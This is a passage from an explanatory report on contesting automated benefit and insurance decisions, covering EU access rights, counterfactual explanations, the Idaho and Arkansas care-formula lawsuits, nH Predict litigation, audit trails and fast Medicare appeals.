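In the EU, a person can ask for more than the letter contains, because Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

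The Court held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither sending her the formula nor describing every step in detail would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

Companies often refuse such requests by claiming a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she can see. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. This is an improvement because the company no longer judges its own claim. But the person may have to wait for that decision, perhaps until long after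 her deadline to appeal.

The ruling covers only decisions automated enough to fall under Article 22, but Article 86 of the AI Act will also apply to decisions in which a human took part. The safest course for a benefit claimant is to request the Article 15 information and file the appeal at the same time.

### What counterfactual explanations leave out

The Court was suggesting what researchers call a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change in someone's data that would have led to a different decision, such as "Had your income been $300 a month lower, you would have qualified." A computer can generate these explanations easily without anyone having to understand the model, and almost anyone can follow them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularised the method in 2017, argued that it would help people contest decisions as well as plan for the future. Two papers from 2026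 cast doubt on how much it helps people contest decisions.

Suppose the income limit for Medicaid is $1,800 a month, Daniel earns $1,500, and the other man's wage record shows $2,100. If the letter says that Daniel would have qualified with $300 less income, he subtracts $300 from his real pay and concludes that he would have to live on $1,200. If it had said that he would have qualified with an income of up to $1,800, he would have noticed that he already qualifies. The software might also have generated the explanation that he would have qualified with a child in his household, which would give him no clue that the wages were wrong.

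Huang and Grote make a similar point about a mortgage applicant whose recorded debts are wrong. Errors like this are random, so no one can ensure that the counterfactual she receives will expose the error. It is much easier to show her the data and ask whether they are correct.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn the problem of wrong data into a formal result. Let *x* be the person's true data and *x̃* the data on file. Let *d* be the correct decision rule and *d̂* the rule the software applies. They call a decision epistemically contestable if

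*d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x)*

In words, the software's answer for the data on file, *d̂(x̃)*, differs from the correct answer for the true data, *d(x)*. Assume that the software's rule is correct, so *d̂ = d*. If the person can prove that the true data are *x*, and *d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃)*, then the decision is epistemically contestable, because *d(x) = d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃)*.

Daniel earns $1,500 (*x*), but the income on file is $2,100 (*x̃*). He qualifies at the first figure but not the second, so he wins if he can prove what he earns. To know that he has a case, he needs the income on file and the limit, and a notice with only "$300 lower" includes neither.

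The result doesn't help the shop assistant with the false Robodebt debt, because the rule itself was wrong and the assumption that *d̂ = d* fails. Her debt still meets the definition of a contestable decision, but she can show that only by comparing the software's rule with the statute. Her letter would have needed to include the sentence "We divided your annual wages into equal fortnightly amounts." A counterfactual such as "You would have owed nothing if your annual wages had been lower" would have treated the averaging as correct.

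Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that if similar people ought to get the same decision, a counterfactual can reveal an error somewhere near the person's case, though not necessarily in that person's own decision. But benefit limits deliberately treat similar people differently. A program with an income limit of $1,800 correctly approves someone earning $1,799 and denies someone earning $1,801.

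Huang and Grote see more value in counterfactuals about characteristics that shouldn't matter. If a rejected applicant would have been accepted had she been white, they think that may be enough to demand a review. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside and look for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, so they disagree with Huang and Grote less than it seems. The right counterfactual is hard to find because an applicant may be rejected only for a combination of characteristics, such as being both black and a woman, and five characteristics can be combined in 31 ways.

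Both papers therefore propose letting people test a limited number of changes themselves, and Huang and Grote would add a caseworker to suggest which ones to try. This would cost money and could expose trade secrets or help people game the system. It is unnecessary for an income limit, because Daniel can do the arithmetic himself if the letter contains the numbers.

For predictions, Freiesleben and colleagues suggest disclosing how often equally good models disagree. Suppose an insurer could have trained 100 such models, and 30 of them would have predicted that Ruth needs more than ten days. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong about her. If the insurer had no good reason to choose its model over the others, that model has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. That would be a good reason to review her case, though a therapist's note that the model didn't use would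 probably help her more.

### Rewriting a vague notice

Here is a letter Daniel might get, modelled on TennCare's wording:

> We looked at the information we have about you. You don't qualify because your income is over the limit. Your coverage ends on 31 March. You can appeal if you think we made a mistake.

The rewritten version, dated 12 March, uses an invented rule number and employer:

> Your Medicaid coverage will end on 31 March because our records show that you earned $2,100 in February. Under section 4.2 of the state Medicaid rules, a single adult qualifies with an income of up to $1,800 a month. If you earned $1,800 or less in February, you still qualify. We used the facts below. If one is wrong, you can send us a document listed beside it or any other proof of the correct information.

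| Fact we used | Where we got it | What you can send if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northside Warehouse paid you $2,100 in February | State wage database, checked on 9 March | February payslips, or a letter from your actual employer |
| This wage record is yours. The birth year on it is 1979 | Computer match using your name | Driving licence or birth certificate |
| You live alone | Your renewal form of 20 February | Lease or tax return naming the other people in your household |
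| You don't receive SSI | Social Security records, checked on 9 March | SSI award letter |

> A computer program matched the wage record to your name and compared the income with the limit. No employee checked the match. You have until 10 June to ask for a hearing. To keep your coverage until the hearing is decided, ask by 30 March. If you lose, you may have to repay the cost of care you received in the meantime. If you miss a date for a good reason, such as illness or because this letter didn't reach you, tell us and we will consider it.

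Daniel has never worked for Northside Warehouse and wasn't born in 1979. His driving licence is enough to show that something went wrong with the match, and his payslips prove that he still qualifies. The letter reveals another man's employer and pay, which intrudes on that man's privacy. Giving only the man's birth year limits the harm, but Daniel needs the employer's name to see that the record isn't his.

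If the problem is missing paperwork, as in Indiana, the letter should list what did arrive: "We received your lease and bank statement on 3 March. We did not receive your February payslip." Someone who posted all three together then knows that the agency probably lost one.

Before using a new denial letter, an agency can put one false statement in it and give it to 20 people who receive the benefit. If most of them can't find the false statement and name a document that would disprove it, the letter needs rewriting.

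## Keeping the record and giving people access to it

Daniel can check the rewritten letter himself because he knows where he works and when he was born, but someone whose benefit depends on a formula usually can't do the same. The man whose home care fell from 40 hours a week to 28 couldn't tell, even from a clearer letter, how the software scored him or whether its formula gives people like him enough hours. For that, he needs the record of his own case and the formula. Idaho and Arkansas both used formulas to set disabled people's care, and lawyers had to sue each state before anyone outside the agency learned what was wrong with its formula.

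### Idaho's hidden spreadsheet

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support at home for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes how the state set a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 people. An assessor interviewed the person and usually a relative or guardian, filled in a form of about six pages, and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and then made further adjustments. The software added more for toileting if the assessor entered "total support" rather than "assistance". The woman then had to plan a year of services within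 the total.

Many budgets fell sharply after the state revised the formula. Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer for the people affected, described some of the cuts to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023). A 40-year-old man's budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000, even though the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence with fewer services. Christie Mathwig's budget fell by 21 percent. She lived in a rural area prone to wildfires and couldn't evacuate or take her medication without help, and the smaller budget didn't cover round-the-clock help.

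Eppink wrote to ask how the state had turned the assessments into dollar amounts. The state's lawyers replied that the method was a "trade secret". He sued in 2012, and within weeks a court ordered the state to disclose it. The method was an Excel spreadsheet with formulas in hidden cells. State employees had written them, so there was no vendor whose business needed protecting. When Eppink's team questioned officials under oath about why particular budgets had fallen so far, each said that a colleague would know, and the referrals eventually led back to officials the team had already questioned.

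### Errors in the data behind the budgets

An analyst at the state agency had built the formula to predict people's future spending from their past spending and assessment answers. He began with 3,512 records. The agency discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about one in five.

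The state argued that 733 records were still a large enough sample. That might have been true if the state had lost the others at random, but its analyst later found that one region was substantially underrepresented because its offices had changed how they kept records. Judge Lynn Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors probably meant there were unknown ones.

State officials estimated that the formula gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of people, or roughly 360 to 540 of the 3,600, but the agency had never checked who they were. Officials pointed out that the average person spent less than their budget, but that didn't help the people whose budgets were too small. The agency also knew that it should recalibrate the formula every year and hadn't done so. One manager testified that lawyers had advised the agency to stop testing and improving the formula during the lawsuit, so the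 formula stayed in use without anyone checking it.

Idaho had once let staff reconsider the budgets the software produced, and they raised 62 percent of those they reconsidered. People with strong cases were probably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so this doesn't mean 62 percent of all budgets were too low. But the high rate should have prompted the agency to investigate the formula, and the agency abolished the reconsideration process instead.

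### What the Idaho courts ordered

Idaho argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget didn't deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The federal appeals court disagreed and kept the cuts on hold. In March 2016, Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in violation of due process.

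Winmill also found the appeals process inadequate. To get a larger budget, people had to show they needed it for their "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the agency had defined. If the agency refused, it didn't tell them why. He ordered the state to define the standard, test and improve the formula, and make sure everyone had a competent person to help them before it confirmed a cut. In *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare now promises to train and pay support workers to provide this help.

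The last part of Winmill's order concerned a 20-page booklet from a commercial test, which assessors used to score people's abilities and behaviour. Assessors copied scores by hand from page to page, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at their booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing. The publisher said that copying would cost it money and that people might prepare their answers in advance. Winmill weighed these concerns using the three *Mathews* factors and ruled for the participants, because nobody can prove a scoring error without showing the page it is on. He suggested protecting the publisher by releasing only the scoring pages and restricting how people could use them.

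A settlement on the state's own formulas went further. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gives any person, not just participants, the right to inspect and copy the formulas, the software, the data behind them and the assessors' training manuals. The state can remove details that would identify someone. Public access matters because few participants could test a statistical model themselves. Eppink's side needed three experts, who cost more than $40,000, and over 2,000 hours of work by lawyers and paralegals.

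### A second secret manual

The state agreed to replace the formula, and the court approved the settlement in January 2017. Idaho chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale for the new system. Its publisher, a professional association, refused to let participants see the assessors' scoring manual, even though anyone could buy it on the association's website for $130.

The participants' lawyers proposed letting people request the manual only after the assessment and only if the state was cutting their budget, and requiring them to sign a form acknowledging the copyright. The publisher still refused, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that August that keeping the manual from participants throughout the process "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reported. By then the publisher had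 let its contract lapse, and it wouldn't work with Idaho again.

Idaho had to start over. According to an account in committee papers from the Idaho Legislature (2026), the state was about to launch the new system in June 2022, the court's deadline, when the participants' lawyers raised new concerns. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), however, Winmill held the agency in contempt, partly because it had delayed the launch on its own instead of asking him for more time. He ordered it to pay the lawyers' costs of monitoring the settlement for a year. But he didn't blame it for choosing that assessment. A working group that included the participants' lawyers had reviewed the options, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether participants could see the manual.

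The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, updated in November 2025, says that the state still hadn't put a fair new system in place. The settlement lets people keep their budget from before the disputed formula if it is higher, so the delay hasn't left them with the original cuts. But it has become part of the argument for cutting payments to some of the companies that provide these people's care. News From The States reports that a 2026 bill would cut those payments by $21.8 million, and that some lawmakers defended it by saying that earlier pay rises were meant to accompany the new system.

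An agency can avoid this by making disclosure a condition of its contract with the test's publisher. If the publisher won't let people see how an assessor scored them, the agency should find that out before it builds a budget system around the test.

### Arkansas's home care algorithm

Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of care directly. Until 2016, nurses in its ARChoices programme for older and disabled people used their own judgement to decide how much help someone needed. The state then adopted a method called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse asked a long list of questions, and software used about 60 of the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help getting out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her couldn't change the result.

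Academic researchers had developed the method, and unlike Idaho's spreadsheet, it wasn't secret. It was still opaque to the people it affected because the state didn't explain which answers had reduced their hours. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, found that no state employee could explain this.

When lawyers examined the system, they found that the state's contractor had installed it incorrectly. The contractor had used a version that didn't account for problems caused by diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Some answers were misleading even when the software worked. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated.

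Bradley Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued in state court in 2017. The trial judge temporarily blocked the state from using the algorithm on them, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order that November in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018, the trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm at all, because its public notice of the new rules hadn't made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. The state tried to restore the algorithm through an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. The state introduced a different system in 2019.

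The Arkansas ruling protected recipients less than the Idaho ruling did. Arkansas lost because of how it had adopted the algorithm, so a state that announced the same algorithm properly could have kept using it without fixing its mistakes. In Idaho, Winmill ruled on whether the formula worked.

### What UnitedHealth must disclose about nH Predict

Patients who sue a private insurer generally can't rely on due process, so the records they can get depend on their other legal claims. In the class action that the estate of Gene Lokken and others brought against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, the main surviving claim is breach of contract. The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the patients have to show that the software made those decisions in their place, but don't have to show that its predictions were wrong.

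The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, drew the line with that question in mind.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Records of its design goals, expected benefits, workings and use, and its developers' names | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Oversight | The company's AI Review Board records on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
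| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Records on buying naviHealth to manage post-acute care, and the savings it expected | The value, revenue and profits of the whole business |
| Facilities | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities, from January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use the tool |

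UnitedHealth wanted to exclude records from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. The court refused because the patients need the earlier records to see what changed.

This is a reasonable line to draw for a contract claim. Source code could show how the tool arrived at 16.6 days for a patient, but not whether a doctor accepted the figure without question. Much better evidence would be a memo describing the tool as a substitute for doctors' judgement, or a record of a coordinator being disciplined for exceeding its predictions.

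However, the order won't show whether the predictions are accurate. In Idaho the participants claimed that the formula was unreliable, so the court needed to know about the 733 records. A patient who claimed that nH Predict underestimates how long people who live alone need care would want the same kind of data, which this order doesn't provide. The order also came more than two years after the lawsuit began, far too late for a patient like Ruth, who has to decide within days whether to leave a nursing facility.

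### How often people win with and without evidence

Stewart's study of 168 cases covers hiring, housing, policing and credit as well as benefits and health care. By the time of the study, 120 of the cases had ended. People succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, such as its inputs, outputs or logic, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits because of public and political pressure.

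This doesn't prove that access to evidence wins cases, and Stewart doesn't claim that it does. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a case looks strong, and a company may settle to keep embarrassing documents out of court. One researcher did all the coding, and in borderline cases he counted people as having partial access if they made specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims were vague. People who could make specific claims would probably have done better whatever their access.

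The group without access is also very small, and the paper counts it inconsistently, with 11 finished cases in the main table, 13 in another and 14 in the full list. The list counts a 2012 challenge to Indiana's welfare automation as a failure, although the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that year that the state's denial letters were unlawful. If that is the same dispute, reclassifying it as a success would double the number of successes without access. Idaho and Arkansas provide better evidence for opening the records, because the records there exposed specific mistakes that had deprived people of care.

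### Rerunning a decision with different facts

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that refused them. A person could ask within 30 days of an adverse decision to rerun it up to 50 times with altered inputs and see how the result changes. The organization would have to use the version of the system that made the original decision. If it hadn't kept that version, a reviewer would presume in the person's favour.

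A person would have grounds for an appeal if a change reversed the outcome or moved their ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if they were already close to the cut-off. A consistent pattern that suggests discrimination would also be grounds. The organization would then have to justify the difference. Stewart offers these numbers as a starting point for regulators.

In Idaho, a participant could have rerun the formula with "total support" instead of "assistance" for toileting and seen how much money depended on that answer. If the assessor had got it wrong, the participant would have known that the error was worth appealing. But rerunning the formula would not have shown him that the state had built it from one-fifth of its records. He would still have needed someone to examine the data.

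Many agencies would object that people could use the tests to learn which answers get the most benefits. Stewart replies that 50 tests aren't enough to map a system with many inputs. They are more than enough for a simple one, since 11 tests can find an income limit to the nearest dollar among 2,048 possibilities. That hardly matters for an income limit, which is public anyway, but it matters more for a home care assessment, where someone might exaggerate. Checking answers against medical records is a better defence than secrecy, because it also catches people who exaggerate without having seen the formula. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

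Organizations could also cheat by making the system behave better during a test than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced checks.

Rerunning a decision protects trade secrets fairly well because the person sees only the results. A competitor could still combine many people's tests to imitate the model, so Stewart suggests watching for coordinated activity, such as a hundred applicants submitting identical changes. But a legal aid office looking for an error that affects all its clients would do the same thing, so the rules would need an exception for legal aid offices.

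The privacy risk is small when people test only their own records. It grows if they compare themselves with others, because in a small programme a diagnosis and a town may be enough to identify someone. A court or agency could let an expert make that comparison under a confidentiality order and give only the findings to the person contesting the decision.

### What to store for each decision

A person can't rerun or check a decision if the agency hasn't kept what went into it. An audit trail is a stored record from which someone can reconstruct a decision. The table shows one, with invented details, for the man whose home care fell to 28 hours.

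| Field | What to store | Entry for this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What changed, and when | Home care cut from 40 to 28 hours a week from 1 June |
| Inputs | Every answer or figure the software used | Walking: "unaided". Dressing: "needs help". 14 other answers |
| Sources | Who supplied each input, when, and from what document | Walking: entered by the nurse at her visit on 5 May, no document cited |
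| Rule or model version | A copy that still runs, with its settings | Hours formula 4.2, in use since 1 March |
| Output | The result and the steps leading to it | 31 points, level 3, 28 hours |
| What the reviewer saw | Every screen and document opened | Score summary only. Doctor's letter of 2 April, describing two falls, not opened |
| What the reviewer changed | Any change, and the reason | No change, no reason entered |
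| Time spent | How long the file was open and active | 50 seconds |
| Notice | An exact copy, with the date and method of sending | Letter posted on 15 May, without the nurse's answers |

With this record, the man can see that the walking answer is wrong. His lawyer can rerun formula 4.2 with "needs one person's help" instead. If that raises his score to 38 points, enough for level 4, which starts at 36 and provides 40 hours, the wrong answer explains the whole cut. The record also shows that the agency had a letter about his falls that the reviewer never opened. That gives him a second argument and the agency a reason to check the reviewer's other cases.

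The agency should store the inputs as they were on the day of the decision, because a database may hold different values by the time the claimant appeals. It should add corrections as new entries so that nobody can overwrite the old ones. If a vendor hosts the software, the contract has to require the vendor to keep each version, or an update could make earlier decisions impossible to reproduce. The agency should keep a fuller record when it uses AI agents, because their summaries can vary.

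The man should get the whole record free when he asks. Outside experts also need the data and test results behind the formula, with names removed, because one person's record isn't enough to find a fault in how the state built the formula.

### Record-keeping rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. The provider and the organization using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. For benefits decisions, these duties apply from December 2027. The Act lists required log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, so an agency could comply without recording how long a reviewer spent on a file or which documents she opened. Regulators can ask for the logs, but the Act gives the person affected no direct right to them,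 though the GDPR lets people request their personal data in the logs.

American rules do more to give people access to records than to make sure that useful records exist.

| US programme | What the person can see | How long records must be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, run by the state | Their case file and the documents the state will use, before and during the hearing | While the case is active and at least 3 years after |
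| Medicaid managed care | Their case file, free and in time for the plan appeal | 10 years for appeal records |
| Medicare Advantage | Records that concern them | 10 years for records that CMS may audit |
| Employer plan | All documents relevant to the claim, free on request | The claims rules set no period for software or its logs |

Under the rule for employer plans, a document counts as relevant if the plan considered or generated it while making the decision, even if the plan didn't rely on it. A patient can therefore argue that a predicted length of stay belongs in her file even if the insurer says a doctor ignored it. But none of these rules clearly requires a plan to keep a working copy of the model or to record what the reviewer read. If nobody saved a number that the software displayed, the plan may have nothing to hand over.

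Six months is too short for many disputes. TennCare took eleven months after its first letter to put Michael Hill in the right category, and under a six-month rule it could have deleted the logs of the original mistake well before then. Stewart suggests three years. Keeping medical details for that long increases the damage a data breach could do, so the agency should restrict who can open old records. But it should keep them for at least as long as it can demand money back, even if that is six years, so that the evidence still exists if someone disputes the demand.

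## Setting appeal deadlines when care is about to stop

Good records help people who have time to wait for them, but a patient whose plan will stop paying for her nursing facility on Friday has to decide by then whether to go home or stay and risk having to pay for the stay herself. If she goes home too early and falls, winning her appeal a month later won't undo the injury.

The length of the wait also determines how much money a patient risks by staying in care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations puts the average cost of a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 at about $14,650, or roughly $500 a day if the stay lasts 29 days. At that price, a patient who stays during a three-day appeal risks $1,500. If the appeal takes 30 days, the normal limit for a Medicare Advantage plan's first decision, she risks $15,000, which few people can afford even with a strong case.

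### How naviHealth uses nH Predict

The best-known disputes over ending care involve nH Predict, a tool owned by naviHealth, which has worked for UnitedHealthcare, Humana and other insurers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that its database covers about six million patients.

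According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates not only the length of a stay but also how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy she will get and how much help she will need afterward. Staff can use these estimates to arrange home care or order safety equipment before she leaves. This is a good use of a prediction, because a wrong guess does little harm.

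The company also says that staff use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care. Care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, do these reviews, and about 1,500 of them work on continuing stays. They can extend coverage but can't end it. Coordinators who aren't sure that a patient still qualifies refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who the company says don't rely on the tool.

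In one case the Senate subcommittee describes, a patient with a projected stay of 16.6 days entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019, and naviHealth denied coverage on the 17th day, according to the patient's attorney. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare only that July, so this case can't show how UnitedHealthcare's own members fared. It does suggest that naviHealth sometimes followed the projection very closely.

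Even on the company's account, the tool can affect when coverage ends. If the prediction leads a coordinator to schedule a review for day 16, a doctor may assess the patient honestly and still end her coverage on day 17, even though a later review would have given her another week. naviHealth could test this by postponing a random sample of reviews by three days. If most of those stays lasted three days longer, when coverage ends would depend more on the review date than on the patients' recovery.

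Insurers can reasonably argue that longer stays aren't always better. The subcommittee cites research, including a study of hip fracture patients, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better. Such studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier. They also compare averages, so they can't show whether Ruth is ready to go home.

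### UnitedHealthcare's denial rates

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute facilities rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities alone rose proportionally much more, from 1.4 to 12.6 percent.

These figures cover initial denials of requests, mostly for admission. They don't include the company's decisions to cut stays short, which is the use of nH Predict that patients complain about most.

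The increase coincided with naviHealth's growing role, but that doesn't prove nH Predict caused it. The dates are also unclear. The company says naviHealth began some of the work in July 2019, while the subcommittee treats 2022 as naviHealth's first full year. If the company is right, the post-acute denial rate rose only to 10.9 percent in naviHealth's first full year, and most of the increase came later.

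Denial rates also rose for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict, so something else probably contributed, such as naviHealth's training or a stricter reading of Medicare's criteria. Any insurer has a financial motive to deny nursing facility stays, whether or not it uses an algorithm. Thirty days of home health visits cost about $1,907 on average in 2022, a fraction of the cost of a nursing facility stay.

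The tool may still explain part of the much steeper rise for nursing facilities. A January 2022 company presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. But the company said in a court filing that coordinators haven't used nH Predict in prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then. Measuring the tool's effect would require comparing patients whose reviewers saw the prediction with similar patients whose reviewers didn't.

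### The fast appeal

Medicare Advantage members can use a fast appeal when their plan is about to end care they are receiving. The fast appeal skips the first step of an ordinary appeal, in which the plan reviews its own decision.

1. The plan gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage two days before coverage ends.
2. The patient asks a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews Medicare decisions, to look at her case. She should do this on the day the notice arrives.
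3. The organization examines the evidence and can restore her coverage.
4. If she loses, she can keep appealing, as far as a federal court, but by then the dispute is usually about who pays for care she has already had or gone without.

When a patient stays in the facility after her coverage ends, the plan pays for those days if she wins her appeal, but she may have to pay for them if she loses.

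The reviewer decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. She needs to show that she requires skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide it. A recent therapy note is therefore much better evidence than an argument about software. A patient can also win without anyone examining the software's prediction, so the plan can keep using the software on other patients.

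### Ruth's appeal, day by day

Suppose that nH Predict projects a 14-day stay for Ruth after her hip surgery, and that the outside reviewer takes three days to decide.

| Day | What happens | Ruth's position |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The plan reviews her file and gives notice that it will stop paying after day 14 | She asks for a fast appeal the same afternoon |
| 13 | Her therapist writes that she needs daily therapy and two people to help her on the stairs | She sends the note to the reviewer |
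| 14 | Her last covered day ends without a decision | She stays, at a possible cost of $500 a day |
| 15 | The reviewer restores her coverage | The plan has to pay for day 15 |
| 18 | The plan asks the facility for updated records | The new notes describe no change |
| 19 | The plan sends a second notice, ending coverage after day 21 | She has to appeal again |
| 22 | The reviewer restores her coverage again | She has won twice and could get a third notice tomorrow |

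Ruth has done everything right and still spent two nights not knowing whether she will have to pay for her bed. If her daughter had been away on day 12, or the therapist had been off work on day 13, Ruth might have gone home.

A plan can have a good reason to send a second notice, because patients recover. Winning on day 15 doesn't entitle Ruth to stay until day 60, and if she had been climbing the stairs alone by day 19, the plan should have reassessed her. But nothing had changed, so the second notice only gave the plan another chance to stop paying if she missed a deadline.

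Sharon Merkley, one of the patients suing Humana, alleges in the complaint that she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal, and five more after another hospital stay a month later.

A patient who wins nearly every appeal can still lose coverage if the plan keeps sending notices, because the plan needs to succeed only once. Suppose she has a 90 percent chance of appealing each notice on time and winning, and the attempts are independent. Her chance of getting through seven notices in a row is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent.

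### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other UnitedHealthcare members sued the company in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. They also cite the staff targets that tied the length of stays to the tool's projections.

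UnitedHealthcare called the allegations unfounded and said medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He left in place the contract claim about who makes coverage decisions and a claim for breach of the implied duty of good faith, which requires each side not to deprive the other of what the contract promised. The court can decide both by comparing the company's conduct with the company's documents, without ruling on how much care anyone needed. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

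The plaintiffs hadn't finished their Medicare appeals, which would normally end a case like this. The law requires a patient to present a claim for benefits and then complete the appeals. A court can sometimes waive the second requirement, but never the first. Humana's *Defendant's Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), filed in the similar case against that company, says that Tunheim waived it for the *Lokken* plaintiffs because they alleged that finishing the appeals would be futile and would cause them irreparable harm. Patients who go without care can get sicker while they wait, and paying them later doesn't reverse that.

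The lawsuit itself has been too slow for some of the patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in February, lists Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull in their own names. By the time UnitedHealth Group filed its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) in August, all three were represented by their estates.

The next question is class certification, which decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all members who had benefits denied because of nH Predict since November 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to request certification. UnitedHealth's response is due on 4 March 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply on 5 April. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's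 injury.

Even if the plaintiffs win, they may not recover the cost of the care they missed. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes one measure of damages as a "price premium", the extra amount members paid for a plan because they expected the promised kind of review. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which can block court challenges to prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue that the company raised this defence more than a year after the deadline.

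### Barrows v. Humana

JoAnne Barrows, an 86-year-old from Minnesota, fractured her leg in a fall at home, and her doctor told her to keep off it for six weeks. According to Axios' *Class-action suit accuses another Medicare insurer of using AI to deny care* (2023), a class-action lawsuit alleges that Humana stopped paying for her post-acute care after two weeks. Her estate is one of five plaintiffs.

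In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana says that it did not use nH Predict to make adverse decisions, and that its medical directors made each denial individually, based only on Medicare's criteria for nursing facilities.

In August 2025, the Kentucky court let four claims go ahead. It followed *Lokken* on contract and good faith, and also allowed claims for fraud and for unjust enrichment, which alleges that Humana unfairly kept money it hadn't earned. The court wrote in one sentence that federal law displaced the unjust enrichment claim, but its reasoning and final order both let the claim proceed. Tunheim had dismissed the equivalent claim in *Lokken* because it was based on medical payments the plaintiffs said the company owed them. The *Barrows* plaintiffs instead sought premiums they had paid for an individual review that they say they never got.

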